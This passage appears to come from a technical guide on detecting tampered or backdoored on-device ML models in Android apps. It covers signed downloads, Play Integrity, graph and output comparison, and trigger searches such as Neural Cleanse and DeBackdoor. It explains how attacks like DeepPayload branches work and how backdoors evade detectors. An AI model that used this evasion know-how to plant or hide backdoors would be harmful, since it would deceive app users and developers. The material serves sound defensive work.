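It is less clear how far Kaggle, one of the sites Google recommends for .tflite models, has adopted OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the sites that have integrated OMS, but describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. A developer should therefore check whether the particular model is signed.

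Checking model signatures seems to lag behind creating them. For models delivered to servers, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that some producers sign their models, but that checking the signatures during download is still manual. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely record how they alter models after downloading them. Neither source covers phone apps.

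### Protections in the app and on the phone

Several protections can make it harder to replace a model after release.

| Protection | Point of entry it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Package signature check | Repackaged app | An attacker may be able to remove the check; downloaded models need their own |
| Play Integrity | Repackaged app | A server has to act on the result; it does not inspect downloaded models |
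| Encrypted model | Repackaged app and shared storage, partly | The app has to decrypt the model to run it |
| Secure hardware | Shared storage, partly | It may protect the keys but not the running model |
| Signed download | Download at run time; shared storage if the app checks at every load | A stolen key or an old signed version can defeat it |

**Package signatures.** Every Android app is signed, and an attacker who repackages it without the developer's key must sign it with a different key. Some apps check their own signature and refuse to run if it has changed. Anti-repackaging measures such as this stopped the attack on 34 of the 116 apps (29%) in the DeepPayload experiment. Li and colleagues found no other effective protection in the apps. The attack failed on another 28 because of limits in their tool, which they expected an attacker could overcome.

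**Play Integrity** is a Google service that lets an app's server check whether a request comes from a genuine copy of the app on a trustworthy phone. Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines three results for the app. "PLAY_RECOGNIZED" means the app and its certificate match a version distributed by Google Play. "UNRECOGNIZED_VERSION" means the certificate or package name does not match Google's records. "UNEVALUATED" means Google could not make the check, for example because the phone was not trustworthy enough. If the server treats "UNEVALUATED" as a pass, an attacker can easily bypass the service.

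A separate result covers the phone, and on Android 13 and later its standard level requires hardware-backed proof that the phone started with a certified version of Android. This matters when the phone's owner is the attacker, since someone with full control of a phone can replace files that are normally protected.

Play Integrity does not identify the model that the app has downloaded, but a developer could add that information. Each Play Integrity request can include a hash of data the developer chooses, so the app could hash its request to the server together with the model's hash. The developer could then see on the server which model a recognised app reported loading. This depends on the app being unaltered and on the model file not changing between being hashed and being used.

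Few Android apps use Play Integrity. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) searched 125,421 apps for signs of Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet, and found neither in about 90% of them. Of 12,847 banking apps, 321 (2.5%) used Play Integrity, while 1,005 referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. The sample includes apps that nobody has updated for years, so adoption may be higher among maintained banking apps. Many apps include Play Integrity only through a library, which may use it to protect the library maker's service rather than the app's own decisions. A reviewer should therefore ask which server decision depends on the Play Integrity result.

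Encrypting a model slows down anyone who wants to copy or alter it, but the surveys described earlier recovered many encrypted Android models. On iPhones, Apple's Core ML can encrypt a model and get the key from Apple when the app first loads the model. The Android recovery rates do not show how well Core ML's encryption works. Encryption also complicates the hash check, because re-encrypting an unchanged model with a new key changes the file, so the release record should include hashes of both the encrypted and decrypted versions.

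**Secure hardware.** Li and colleagues recommend using secure hardware to store and run models. A protected part of the phone can hide a decryption key from other apps, but an attacker who controls the phone may still reach the model if it runs in ordinary memory. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a stronger system for data centres, which releases the decryption key only after the hardware proves that it meets the model owner's conditions. But that system cannot distinguish a genuine hardware key from one that an attacker has extracted.

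**Signed downloads.** The app contains a public key and rejects any downloaded model without a valid signature. The private key should not be on the download server, or an intruder there could sign a replacement model. The app should check the signature each time it loads the model, because another program could change the file after the download. The signed data must include a version number, and the app must reject versions below a set minimum. Otherwise an attacker could send an old model with a known fault, and its signature would still be valid.

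### Altered code around an intact model

A model that matches the released one can still give wrong answers if someone has changed the code that prepares its input. Before a photo reaches the model, the app may resize it, rotate it and convert its colour values. Sang and colleagues attacked this step by changing the values for height, width and rotation, without changing the model file. The attacker did not need to know how the model worked.

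The researchers inserted their code into 261 of the 320 apps that used ML Kit (81.56%), but this figure does not measure how many of those apps then gave wrong answers. In the paper's two example apps, face detection and selfie segmentation (separating a person from the background) stopped working after the rotation value changed. The paper also says that most of a random sample of altered apps malfunctioned, but does not give the sample size. The attack required repackaging the apps, and some could not be installed afterwards.

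The altered code affected every input, so this was sabotage rather than a backdoor. An attacker could presumably add a condition so that the code changed only certain photos. Sang and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could alter the code that interprets the model's scores.

The hash check therefore needs to cover the app's code and settings as well as its models. A package signature check should catch changes made by an outsider after release, but not changes made by someone inside the developer's build process. To catch those, the developer can keep a few fixed test photos and record the numbers the model receives after the app prepares them. A later version should produce the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences, unless someone has deliberately changed the preparation code.

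### Withdrawing a model and rolling back

If a mismatch looks like tampering, the developer should first stop the altered model from making important decisions. The server can switch off the feature, require another check or make the decision itself. Play Integrity also reports the app's version number, so the server can refuse sensitive requests from a withdrawn version.

To roll back a packaged model, the developer has to publish a new app version that contains the earlier model, because Android normally won't install a lower version number over a higher one. Some users will keep the bad version until they update. A downloaded model is quicker to replace, but a rule that rejects old versions will also reject a legitimate rollback. The developer can avoid this by signing the earlier model again under a new version number, and can raise the minimum version so that the app refuses the withdrawn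 file. A phone that stays offline won't receive either change.

The earlier model has to come from before the tampering. If the attacker had access to the build machines for three months, last month's version is not safe. If the supplier's original contained the backdoor, every version based on it may contain it too. The developer should also replace any signing key the attacker could have used.

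### A worked example

Suppose that a payment app has two packaged models, one that matches faces and one that reads bank cards. A third model, which scores payments for fraud, downloads after installation. The reviewer should expect a record like this, with full hashes in place of the shortened ones:

| | Face matcher | Card reader | Payment scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | In the package | In the package | Downloaded |
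| Origin | Encrypted file from a supplier | Public model adapted by the developer | Trained by the developer |
| Evidence of origin | Supplier's signature | Original's hash and signed conversion record | Signed training and conversion records |
| Released version | 3.2 | 1.7 | 14 |
| Hash at release | 81c4… | d09e… | 5e07… |
| Hash in the published package | 81c4… | d09e… | Not applicable |
| Hash on the test phone | 81c4… | d09e… | a93b… |
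| Settings and related files | Match | Match | Match |
| Result | Same as supplied | Same as released | Mismatch |

The record should also give the app's version and signing certificate, the phone and Android version, the date and the tester's name. For the face matcher, it should include the hash of the decrypted model if the supplier will provide it.

The reviewer looks up the hash a93b… and finds that it belongs to version 13 of the payment scorer, which the developer withdrew two weeks earlier because of a fault. The signature is valid, so a signature check alone would have passed the file. The phone had kept an old copy, and the app had no minimum version that would make it reject that copy. The developer needs to add a minimum version and repeat the test. If the hash had matched no released version, and no processing by the app could explain the mismatch, the reviewer would have saved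 the file and started the withdrawal procedure.

The face matcher passed this check, but nobody outside the supplier has examined what it does, so it still needs to be tested for a backdoor.

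## Comparing the model's structure and outputs with a trusted copy

A hash comparison shows that two model files differ, but not what changed. To find out, a tester who has a trusted copy can compare the two model graphs to look for added operations, then run both models on the same inputs to look for changed answers.

### Reading the model graph

Netron, a free viewer, draws each operation as a box and the data flowing between operations as lines. Selecting a box shows the size of its inputs and outputs and any constants it uses. The tester should open the model file that ships with the app and follow the lines backwards from the output, because any backdoor has to affect the output.

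The clean person detector that Ring and Divyanshu used has a single path from the picture to the answer. Their backdoored version adds paths from the input that check the red, green and blue values, and a group of operations near the end that chooses between the original answer and the attacker's. DeepPayload's branch also has to detect a trigger and override the answer, so it changes the model's structure in similar ways.

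| Sign in the graph | Purpose in a backdoored model | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A second path from input to output | Takes the picture to the trigger detector | The model examines the picture at two scales |
| An unexpected resize | Fits the picture to the detector, which takes 160 × 160 pixels in DeepPayload | The developer built picture preparation into the model |
| A constant with the same shape as the output | Holds the target output | The last layer adds a fixed correction to each score |
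| A multiplication and addition that merge two paths just before the output | Selects one of two answers | The model combines two sets of scores |
| Operations that the declared architecture lacks | Compare pixel values or cut out a corner of the picture | The converter added them |

Many clean classifiers have a constant with one number per category, because the last layer adds the same fixed correction to the scores for every input. A target output is different because the model multiplies it by a value from the second path, which depends on the input.

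Names and file size are poor guides to whether a model has been backdoored. Li and colleagues gave the new output the same name as the old one so that apps would still find it, and their trigger detector has 30,625 weights, less than 1% of the 3.5 million in MobileNetV2. The detector's layers are more distinctive because several take the maximum value over the whole picture, which helps detect a small object anywhere in it.

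Reviewers can miss such signs, as most did in the study by Langford and colleagues. Spotting them is even harder in complex models that handle both pictures and text, as Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*.

A trusted copy makes the model much easier to check. The tester can list each graph's operations, with the size of the data at each step, and use a program to compare the two lists. If the same version of the converter produced both files with the same settings, the lists should match, and every extra operation needs an explanation. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep an accurate specification of the original architecture for this comparison.

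If the lists differ, the tester can disconnect the extra path in a copy of the file and run the model again. Childress and colleagues report that removing the added branch in one experiment cut the attack success rate from 100% to 2% and left clean accuracy intact. That branch came from *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this class of backdoor. Removing the path helps confirm what it does, but the app should go back to the trusted copy, since a repaired file could contain a second branch.

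### What a graph comparison misses

Automatic tools can flag graphs that nobody has tampered with. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes a checker for a different structural backdoor, which leaks data between users whose requests a server processes together. Out of 1,680 public model files, the checker proved 361 free of such leaks and flagged 269. It flagged them because of an ordinary quantisation operation that calculates one range for the whole group of requests. The leak was real but hard to exploit, and there was no sign that anyone had added it on purpose. The checker reached neither result for the other 1,050 files, because it needs fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation, and many public models don't meet those conditions.

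A backdoor in the weights leaves the graph unchanged. *(A)iSpy* (2026), a study of attacks on machine-learning infrastructure, compares a clean and an attacked image classifier. Both have 49 operations in the same order, the same data sizes and a file size of 42.65 MB. BARWM, which Wei and colleagues designed to keep the model's original structure, would also pass a graph comparison.

The tester can also compare the weights, which should be identical if nobody retrained or reconverted the model. Ordinary retraining usually changes whole layers, so a change confined to one narrow channel in each layer would suggest the kind of replacement that Qi and colleagues made. If all the weights changed slightly, the tester can't tell from the weights alone whether the cause was a routine update or an attack.

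Published detection rates for malicious graph structures are scarce. Ring and Divyanshu show HiddenLayer's scanner flagging a file they backdoored themselves, but don't say how many such files it finds or how many clean files it wrongly flags. Childress and colleagues note that most public test collections contain backdoors in data or weights, which makes it hard to compare tools that look for added branches.

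### Running both models on the same inputs

In a paired comparison, the tester runs the suspect model and the trusted copy on the same inputs and examines every difference in their outputs. The trusted copy's answers take the place of labels, so the tester can use thousands of unlabelled photos of the kind the app normally receives.

The test setup must not introduce differences of its own. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) prepared each picture once and gave every version of a model exactly the same numbers. Rane also ran the original model twice to confirm that its outputs matched. A tester should do the same, then record both models' answers and scores for every input.

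The DeepPayload experiment on MobileNetV2 shows what this can reveal. Li and colleagues used 2,000 pictures, and accuracy fell from 65.3% to 64.2%, which implies a false activation rate of about 1.7%. They published only the accuracy figures, but the expected disagreements follow from them:

- The backdoor activates by mistake on 0.017 × 2,000 = 34 pictures.
- The trusted copy gets about 65.3% of these right, or 22 pictures. The suspect model gets them wrong, so its accuracy falls by 22 ÷ 2,000 = 1.1 points.
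- The trusted copy already gets the other 12 wrong. The suspect model gives a different wrong answer, which has no effect on accuracy.
- On the remaining 1,966 pictures, the two models give the same answer.

The tester therefore gets a list of 34 disagreements, and the suspect model's output is "dog" in every one. The trusted copy's outputs for the same pictures might include "teapot", "bridge" and "cat". This pattern is very hard to explain as an accident in a model with 1,000 categories.

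An unpaired accuracy test could not detect this change, because two separate tests of one clean model often differ by as much. If the pictures have labels, a paired test can count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Here the counts are 22 and 0. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of all 22 going the same way would be 2 × 0.5²², or about one in two million. This shows that the suspect model is worse, but a poor conversion could also cause that. The evidence for a backdoor is that all the changed answers are the same label.

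### Innocent reasons for disagreement

Converting a model without quantisation should change almost none of its answers. Rane converted five public models with four common tools, including LiteRT, and compared them with the originals on 7,854 pictures or 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 strict full-precision conversions changed any answers.

Quantisation changes many more answers. LiteRT's standard 8-bit conversion changed 2.42% of ResNet50's answers, although accuracy fell by only 0.42 points. With another tool, ONNX Runtime, the 8-bit version corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy barely changed. Quantisation alone could therefore cause more disagreements between an 8-bit suspect model and a full-precision trusted copy than the 1.7% caused by DeepPayload.

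Predictions can also differ between two untampered 8-bit versions of a model. When Rane built the LiteRT version of ResNet50 twice, using different calibration images to guide the rounding, the predictions differed on 1.60% of the test images.

The hardware can also affect a model's outputs. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same 8-bit ResNet50 on several processors. Two processors that used the same low-level routine for 8-bit arithmetic agreed on all 1,000 pictures, while pairs with different routines agreed on 958 to 965. At full precision, every pair agreed on all 1,000.

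Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, got a different result with TFLite. Two ARM processors gave identical 8-bit outputs for two models on 500 pictures each, even though timing measurements indicated that the processors used different routines. Shin's comparisons used other software, which may round differently at the end of each calculation. Both studies used development boards or computers instead of phones. The safest approach is to run the suspect model and the trusted copy on the same phone with the same software.

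A legitimate update can change many of a model's outputs, so the right trusted copy for version 15 is version 15 from the developer's training records, not version 14. If only version 14 is available and many outputs have changed to the same answer, the change is still worth investigating, but it may be legitimate. The developer may, for instance, have added training pictures for a category that the old version often missed.

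### Setting a tolerance

To decide how much disagreement is normal, the tester can repeat the conversion from the trusted full-precision model:

1. Convert it with the recorded converter version, settings and calibration data. If the result matches the suspect file byte for byte, the suspect file is an honest conversion and needs no tolerance.
2. Otherwise, make several more conversions, changing only what the records leave open, such as the choice of calibration pictures.
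3. Compare these clean versions with each other on the test inputs. For each pair, note the number of disagreements and the largest number that move to any single answer.
4. Compare the suspect file with each clean version, and investigate if either number is higher than it was among the clean versions.

If you compare a suspect file with 19 clean versions made in the same way, it has a one in 20 chance of showing the highest average disagreement with the others even if nobody has tampered with it. A single high result is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering.

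The number of disagreements alone is often not enough. Rane's 1.60% would be 32 disagreements in 2,000 pictures, almost the same as the 34 expected from DeepPayload. However, the two sets of disagreements would look very different:

| | Different rounding | A branch that activates by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| New answer | Usually the trusted copy's close second choice | The same answer every time |
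| Trusted copy's original answer | Usually a near tie | Often a confident one |
| New scores | Close to the old ones | Identical for all affected pictures |

In one of Rane's examples, a typical rounding change, the original model scored a picture at 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel, and the 8-bit version put cocker spaniel first. If 32 such changes were spread evenly over 1,000 categories, each category would gain about 0.03 pictures. Real changes cluster among similar categories, such as dog breeds, so a few pictures could move to the same category, but a gain of 34 is far outside that pattern.

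The tester can remove much of the rounding noise by setting aside pictures where the original model's top two scores are nearly tied. LiteRT's 8-bit conversion of DeiT, a small image classifier, changed the answers for 73 of 2,000 pictures (3.65%), and 84% of those changes were in the tenth of pictures where the original's top two scores were closest. Setting that tenth aside would leave about 12 changed answers. If a backdoor's false activations were equally likely on every kind of picture, about 31 of 34 would remain.

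Rane recommends the opposite selection for checking the quality of a conversion. He chose the 200 pictures with the smallest gap between the top two scores and flagged any converted model that changed at least one answer. This caught all 40 image models that had changed at least 0.5% of answers in the full test and flagged none of the 27 exact conversions. The method is a good way to find out whether two conversions differ at all, but none of the 40 models had a backdoor, so the result is not a detection rate for backdoors.

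Setting aside near ties works poorly when quantisation has badly damaged the model. LiteRT's 8-bit conversion changed 10.68% of answers in MobileNetV3 and 17.44% in EfficientNet, both designed to be efficient, and many of the changed answers had high confidence before conversion. Accuracy fell by 2.76 points in MobileNetV3 and 9.60 points in EfficientNet. A developer with such a model should improve the conversion before interpreting the disagreements.

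When a model has only two possible answers, a changed answer can only become the other one, so the tester needs a different measure. The tester can instead count how many answers change in each direction. If 30 pictures change from "person" to "not a person" and two change the other way, while clean conversions show an even split, the imbalance needs an explanation.

### When every output matches

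A backdoor with a precise trigger can produce no disagreements in a paired comparison. Ring and Divyanshu's branch, for example, returns the original scores unless the input contains the exact red patch that triggers it. Comparing the graphs would still reveal the added operations.

BARWM, by contrast, passes a graph comparison, but retraining changes the model's answers on ordinary pictures. The share of disagreements has to be at least as large as the change in accuracy, so the pneumonia model whose accuracy fell by 4.8 points must have disagreed with its original on at least 4.8% of the test pictures. It is therefore best to consider the two comparisons together.

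| Graph | Outputs on ordinary inputs | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra path | Match | A branch with a precise trigger, or unused operations | Find out who added the path and what it does |
| Extra path | Differ, mostly towards one answer | A branch that sometimes activates by mistake | Stop using the file and keep it as evidence |
| Same | Differ, mostly on near ties | A different conversion | Repeat the conversion and compare again |
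| Same | Differ on confident answers too | Retrained weights or a damaged conversion | Check the training and conversion records, then test for triggers |
| Same | Match | No change, or a precise backdoor in the weights | Compare the weights, then test for triggers |

If there are no disagreements, the tester can calculate an upper limit on the false activation rate. Suppose that the backdoor activates by mistake on a share q of ordinary inputs. The chance of seeing no activation in n independent inputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

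(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 2,000 inputs and no disagreements, the false activation rate is below about 0.15%. With Rane's 7,854 pictures, the limit is about 0.04%. To get below 0.01%, a tester needs 30,000 inputs.

The inputs must be independent and similar to those the app receives. A thousand frames from one video provide much less evidence than a thousand separate photos. In an 8-bit comparison where rounding already causes some disagreements, the tester can apply the formula to a narrower event, such as a change in a confident answer. The tester has to define "confident" before the test, because a definition chosen afterward could exclude an unwelcome result.

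This limit applies only to inputs without the trigger, so a result of "below 0.15%" means that the model rarely misbehaves on ordinary photos. It isn't the probability that the model has a backdoor or that an attack will succeed. A backdoor can have a false activation rate of zero and an attack success rate of 100%, as Ring and Divyanshu's did, and testing more ordinary photos would not reveal it.

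A tester can make the comparison more useful by adding likely triggers to some of the inputs, such as coloured squares, stickers, handwritten letters and face masks. The trusted copy will sometimes change its answer too, because a sticker can hide part of an object, so the tester should look for cases where only the suspect model repeatedly switches to the same answer. Childress and colleagues describe a similar method for monitoring models in use, and note that it requires guessing the trigger.

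## Searching for an unknown trigger when no trusted copy exists

A developer who gets a model from an outside supplier may have no trusted copy to compare it with. A tester can still run a trigger search, which uses optimisation to look for a small change that makes the model give the same output for every ordinary input it is applied to. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, and many later detectors build on it or try to remove one of its requirements.

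### How Neural Cleanse works

To make a clean classifier label every photo "dog", a tester has to change the photos a lot, because cats, bridges and teapots must all resemble dogs. If the model has a backdoor whose target output is "dog", adding the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse measures the smallest change that works for each category and looks for a category where that change is unusually small.

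The change consists of a pattern Δ, which holds new colour values, and a mask m, which has a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 0, the pixel stays as it was. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel. The altered version of a picture x is:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a category c. Find the mask and pattern that minimise ℓ(f(x′), c) + λ × |m| over a set of clean pictures. The first part is the loss, which is low when the model answers c. The second part, |m|, is the sum of all the mask values, or roughly the number of pixels changed. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures end up in c.
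2. Repeat this for every category.
3. Compare the sizes of the masks and flag any that is abnormally small.

Step 1 relies on gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each number in the mask and pattern changed slightly. The search uses them to adjust the numbers repeatedly, reducing the loss until it stops falling.

Step 3 uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median:

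anomaly index = |mask size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. Neural Cleanse flags a category if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

For example, a ten-category model might need masks of 12, 68, 74, 79, 83, 87, 90, 96, 101 and 110 pixels, where the 12-pixel mask is the one for "dog".

- The median is halfway between 83 and 87, or 85.
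- The distances from it are 73, 17, 11, 6, 2, 2, 5, 11, 16 and 25, and their median is 11.
- The index for "dog" is 73 ÷ (1.4826 × 11) = 4.5. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.0.

The tester would flag "dog" and could then put the recovered pattern on new photos to confirm that it works.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognise digits, road signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean originals all had an index below 2. The recovered trigger did not always resemble the real one. In one face model, the attacker's trigger had a mask size of 3,481, but the search found a pattern of size 311, in a different part of the picture, that activated the same backdoor. A tester should therefore not dismiss a recovered pattern just because it looks like meaningless specks.

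The threshold of 2 is fairly loose. If mask sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, each category would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, and a ten-category model would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. Real mask sizes may not follow that distribution, but in a backdoored model that recognises 1,283 people, the method flagged 23 untargeted categories along with the real target.

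The index is useless for a model with only two outputs, because both masks are equally far from the median and each has an index of 1 ÷ 1.4826 = 0.67 whatever their sizes. A tester would have to compare the masks with those from similar clean models.

### Why the search can miss a backdoor

Neural Cleanse assumes that one small trigger works on every input. If the "dog" mask in the example had 60 pixels instead of 12, its index would be only 1.5 and the model would pass. In the road-sign model, Wang and colleagues could not detect white squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. BARWM's trigger is even harder for this method to find because it spreads over the whole picture and differs from one picture to the next.

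An attacker can also create several target outputs, so that small masks are no longer unusual. This defeated the index in the road-sign model when more than eight of the 43 categories had their own trigger. The trigger may also work on only one kind of input, for example by making the model label cats as dogs without affecting how it labels rabbits. The tester then has to search every pair of source and target categories, or 90 searches for ten categories and 999,000 for a thousand.

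The method also needs useful gradients, which a DeepPayload branch does not provide. Its selector passes on the original scores unchanged until the detector activates, so a small step towards the trigger produces no sign of the branch in the output. The search therefore measures only the clean original network. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that Neural Cleanse flagged no category in models with a backdoor in their architecture. The triggers in that study were also invisible, so the architecture may not be the only reason. Reading the model graph is a better test for this kind of backdoor.

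An 8-bit file causes a similar problem. Rounding turns smooth changes into steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Ma and colleagues avoided this by storing the rounded weights at full precision, but Neural Cleanse still missed more than half of their backdoors.

### Searching with queries alone

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger search that needs no gradients. The tester only has to run the model and read its scores, so the search can use the converted file as it ships. The tester also needs about 32 clean pictures and a list of trigger types to try, such as patches, colour filters and faint patterns blended into the whole picture.

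The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and changes one thing at a time, such as a pixel, the shape or the position. It keeps changes that improve the trigger. Early on, it also keeps some that make it worse, so that it does not get stuck on a mediocre one.

Attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search because most small improvements don't change any answers. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smoothed version. For each picture with the trigger, let d be the target's score minus the highest other score:

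smoothed success = average of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λd))

Suppose a model scores a cat photo containing the trigger at 0.30 for "dog" and 0.60 for "cat", and a small change to the trigger moves these scores to 0.40 and 0.50. The model still answers "cat", so the attack success rate stays at zero. With λ = 10, smoothed success rises from 0.05 to 0.27, so the search keeps the change.

Popovic and colleagues recommend a λ of 0.6 and flag a model when smoothed success exceeds 95%. If the scores are probabilities, no model can reach that threshold, because d is at most 1 and smoothed success is therefore at most 65%. They probably used the raw scores that a network calculates before turning them into probabilities. If an app's model outputs only probabilities, the difference between their natural logarithms gives the same d as the raw scores.

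The table shows part of the comparison, for ResNet50 models that sort pictures into 20 categories. Each cell gives the share of backdoored models that a method detected, followed by the share of clean models that it wrongly flagged.

| Method | Patch that works on every category | Patch that works on one category | Natural feature as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBackdoor | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
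| FreeEagle, which examines internal values | 99% / 4% | 74% / 3% | 62% / 5% |
| Neural Cleanse | 75% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 3% |
| STRIP, which checks inputs at run time | 44% / 5% | 10% / 5% | 8% / 5% |

Popovic and colleagues, who developed DeBackdoor, made this comparison themselves and took most of the other methods' figures from an earlier paper. DeBackdoor's list of trigger types also included suitable ones for the attacks tested, and they acknowledge that it could miss a new kind of attack. Its lowest detection rate in the full comparison was 74%, for a colour filter that worked on only one category of road sign.

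The method did surprisingly well on LIRA, an attack that gives each picture its own faint trigger. Popovic and colleagues found that models backdoored this way also learn to respond to a single shared pattern, which the search can find. Across six groups of backdoored models, average smoothed success ranged from 59% to 99%, compared with 10% to 16% in clean models. Four of the six averages fell below the standard 95% threshold, so a tester using it would have missed some of these models. BARWM might leave a similar shared pattern, but nobody has reported testing it with DeBackdoor.

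A precise added branch is also a problem for query-only search. The scores stay the same until the complete trigger is present, so smoothed success gives no more guidance than a gradient would. Suppose a branch checks one pixel for one exact colour. There are about 16.8 million possible colours, so even a search limited to the correct pixel would have only a 0.06% chance of finding the right colour in 10,000 random guesses. It makes sense to try obvious values such as pure red by hand first.

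The search usually takes 10,000 steps for each category. With 32 pictures per step, that is 320,000 predictions. These took about a minute or less on a data-centre graphics card. At 20 milliseconds per prediction, a phone would take 1.8 hours per category, or 18 hours for ten categories and 74 days for a thousand. Ma and colleagues used an ordinary computer that needed six seconds for each 8-bit prediction. At that speed, one category would take 22 days.

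### Classifiers trained on other models

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The tester collects many models of both kinds, calculates statistics from each one's weights and trains the classifier on those statistics. The classifier can then judge a new model in seconds without running it on any photos. The winning entry in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, was trained on 1,000 models.

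Much of the evidence on this approach comes from TrojAI, a research programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), classifiers based on weights work best on small models and when they have many examples to learn from ("trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor). They lose accuracy on large models, where the backdoor's effect on the weights is small compared with normal variation. Detectors in the programme were also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and a tester usually doesn't know which settings a supplier used.

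For an app model, a tester would probably have to train hundreds of examples with the same architecture and put them all through the same conversion. But Reese and colleagues found detection much easier when all the models came from one public original, because the tester could examine how each differed from it. Many app models are adapted from public versions of MobileNet, so a tester may be able to get the original even when no trusted copy of the finished model exists.

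### Checking each photo while the app runs

STRIP checks the inputs for triggers instead of examining the model beforehand. It blends each incoming photo with several clean ones and runs the model on every blend. Blending an ordinary cat photo with photos of a bridge, a teapot and a rabbit should produce varied, uncertain answers. If the photo contains a strong trigger, the model keeps giving the target output with high confidence.

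STRIP measures this uncertainty as entropy, where pᵢ is the score for category i:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 have an entropy of 1.49, while scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.22. If the average entropy over all the blends is below a threshold set on clean photos, the app rejects the photo.

STRIP may miss a faint trigger, because the trigger has to survive blending. It also does badly if the trigger works only on inputs from one category, because blending hides that category's features too. In the full comparison by Popovic and colleagues, STRIP detected at most 11% of such category-specific backdoors.

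Once Neural Cleanse has found a trigger, it can also supply a run-time filter that rejects photos that strongly activate the same neurons as the recovered trigger. With the filter set to reject 5% of clean photos, it missed fewer than 2% of triggered photos in the four BadNets models that Wang and colleagues tested. In two models with a different kind of backdoor, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%. Rejecting 5% of clean photos would annoy users of most apps.

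An attacker who owns the phone can remove a check that runs on it, but a server that receives the photo can run the check instead. None of the experiments above ran on a phone, so the last two columns of the table below are inferences from what each method needs.

| Method | What the tester needs | Works on a .tflite file? | Practical on a phone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Gradients and clean inputs | Only after rebuilding the model | No |
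| DeBackdoor | Scores, about 32 clean inputs and a list of trigger types | Yes | Yes, if there are few categories |
| Classifier trained on models | Readable weights and many example models | Only if the examples had the same conversion | No need, since the model does not run |
| STRIP | Scores and clean inputs to blend | Yes | Yes, but 100 blends at 20 milliseconds add two seconds per photo |

### Detection rates in TrojAI

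TrojAI's evidence is more independent than tests run by the detectors' own developers. Research teams submitted detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams had not seen. NIST also published sets of models and a leaderboard that other researchers can use.

The programme's main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. These are results for the teams' trigger-search methods:

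| Type of model | Date of test | Best AUC | Other teams' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 and 0.71 |
| Image classifier | December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 and 0.65 |
| Image classifier | February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.90 and 0.61 |
| Image classifier | September 2022 | 0.86 | |
| Object detector | February 2023 | 0.93 | |
| Android malware classifier | November 2023 | 0.99 | |
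| Network traffic classifier | February 2024 | 0.71 | |

Someone with only one model to judge can't rely heavily on a detector with an AUC of 0.91. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with this AUC that wrongly flags 5% of clean models finds only about 60% of backdoored ones. The results may also overstate the detectors' accuracy, since teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and adjust it to the hidden test. Reese and colleagues report that overfitting was a constant problem and that methods developed for one type of model often failed on another.

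Many false alarms came from natural trojans, the report's term for shortcuts that a clean model learned by itself. For example, a model trained on cows in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow. One TrojAI team developed Ex-Ray to recognise these shortcuts. It finds the internal features that normally separate two categories, then checks whether the recovered trigger changes mostly the same ones. If so, the trigger is probably natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one earlier detector by 17% to 41%. A natural shortcut can still be dangerous because an attacker can exploit it without altering the model.

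Detectors had mixed results on backdoors that work only some of the time. In models that answer questions about a text, the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05 when the trigger was unreliable. In a small test on 12 large language models, some detectors with a perfect AUC on reliable triggers did much worse on unreliable ones, and the worst did little better than guessing.

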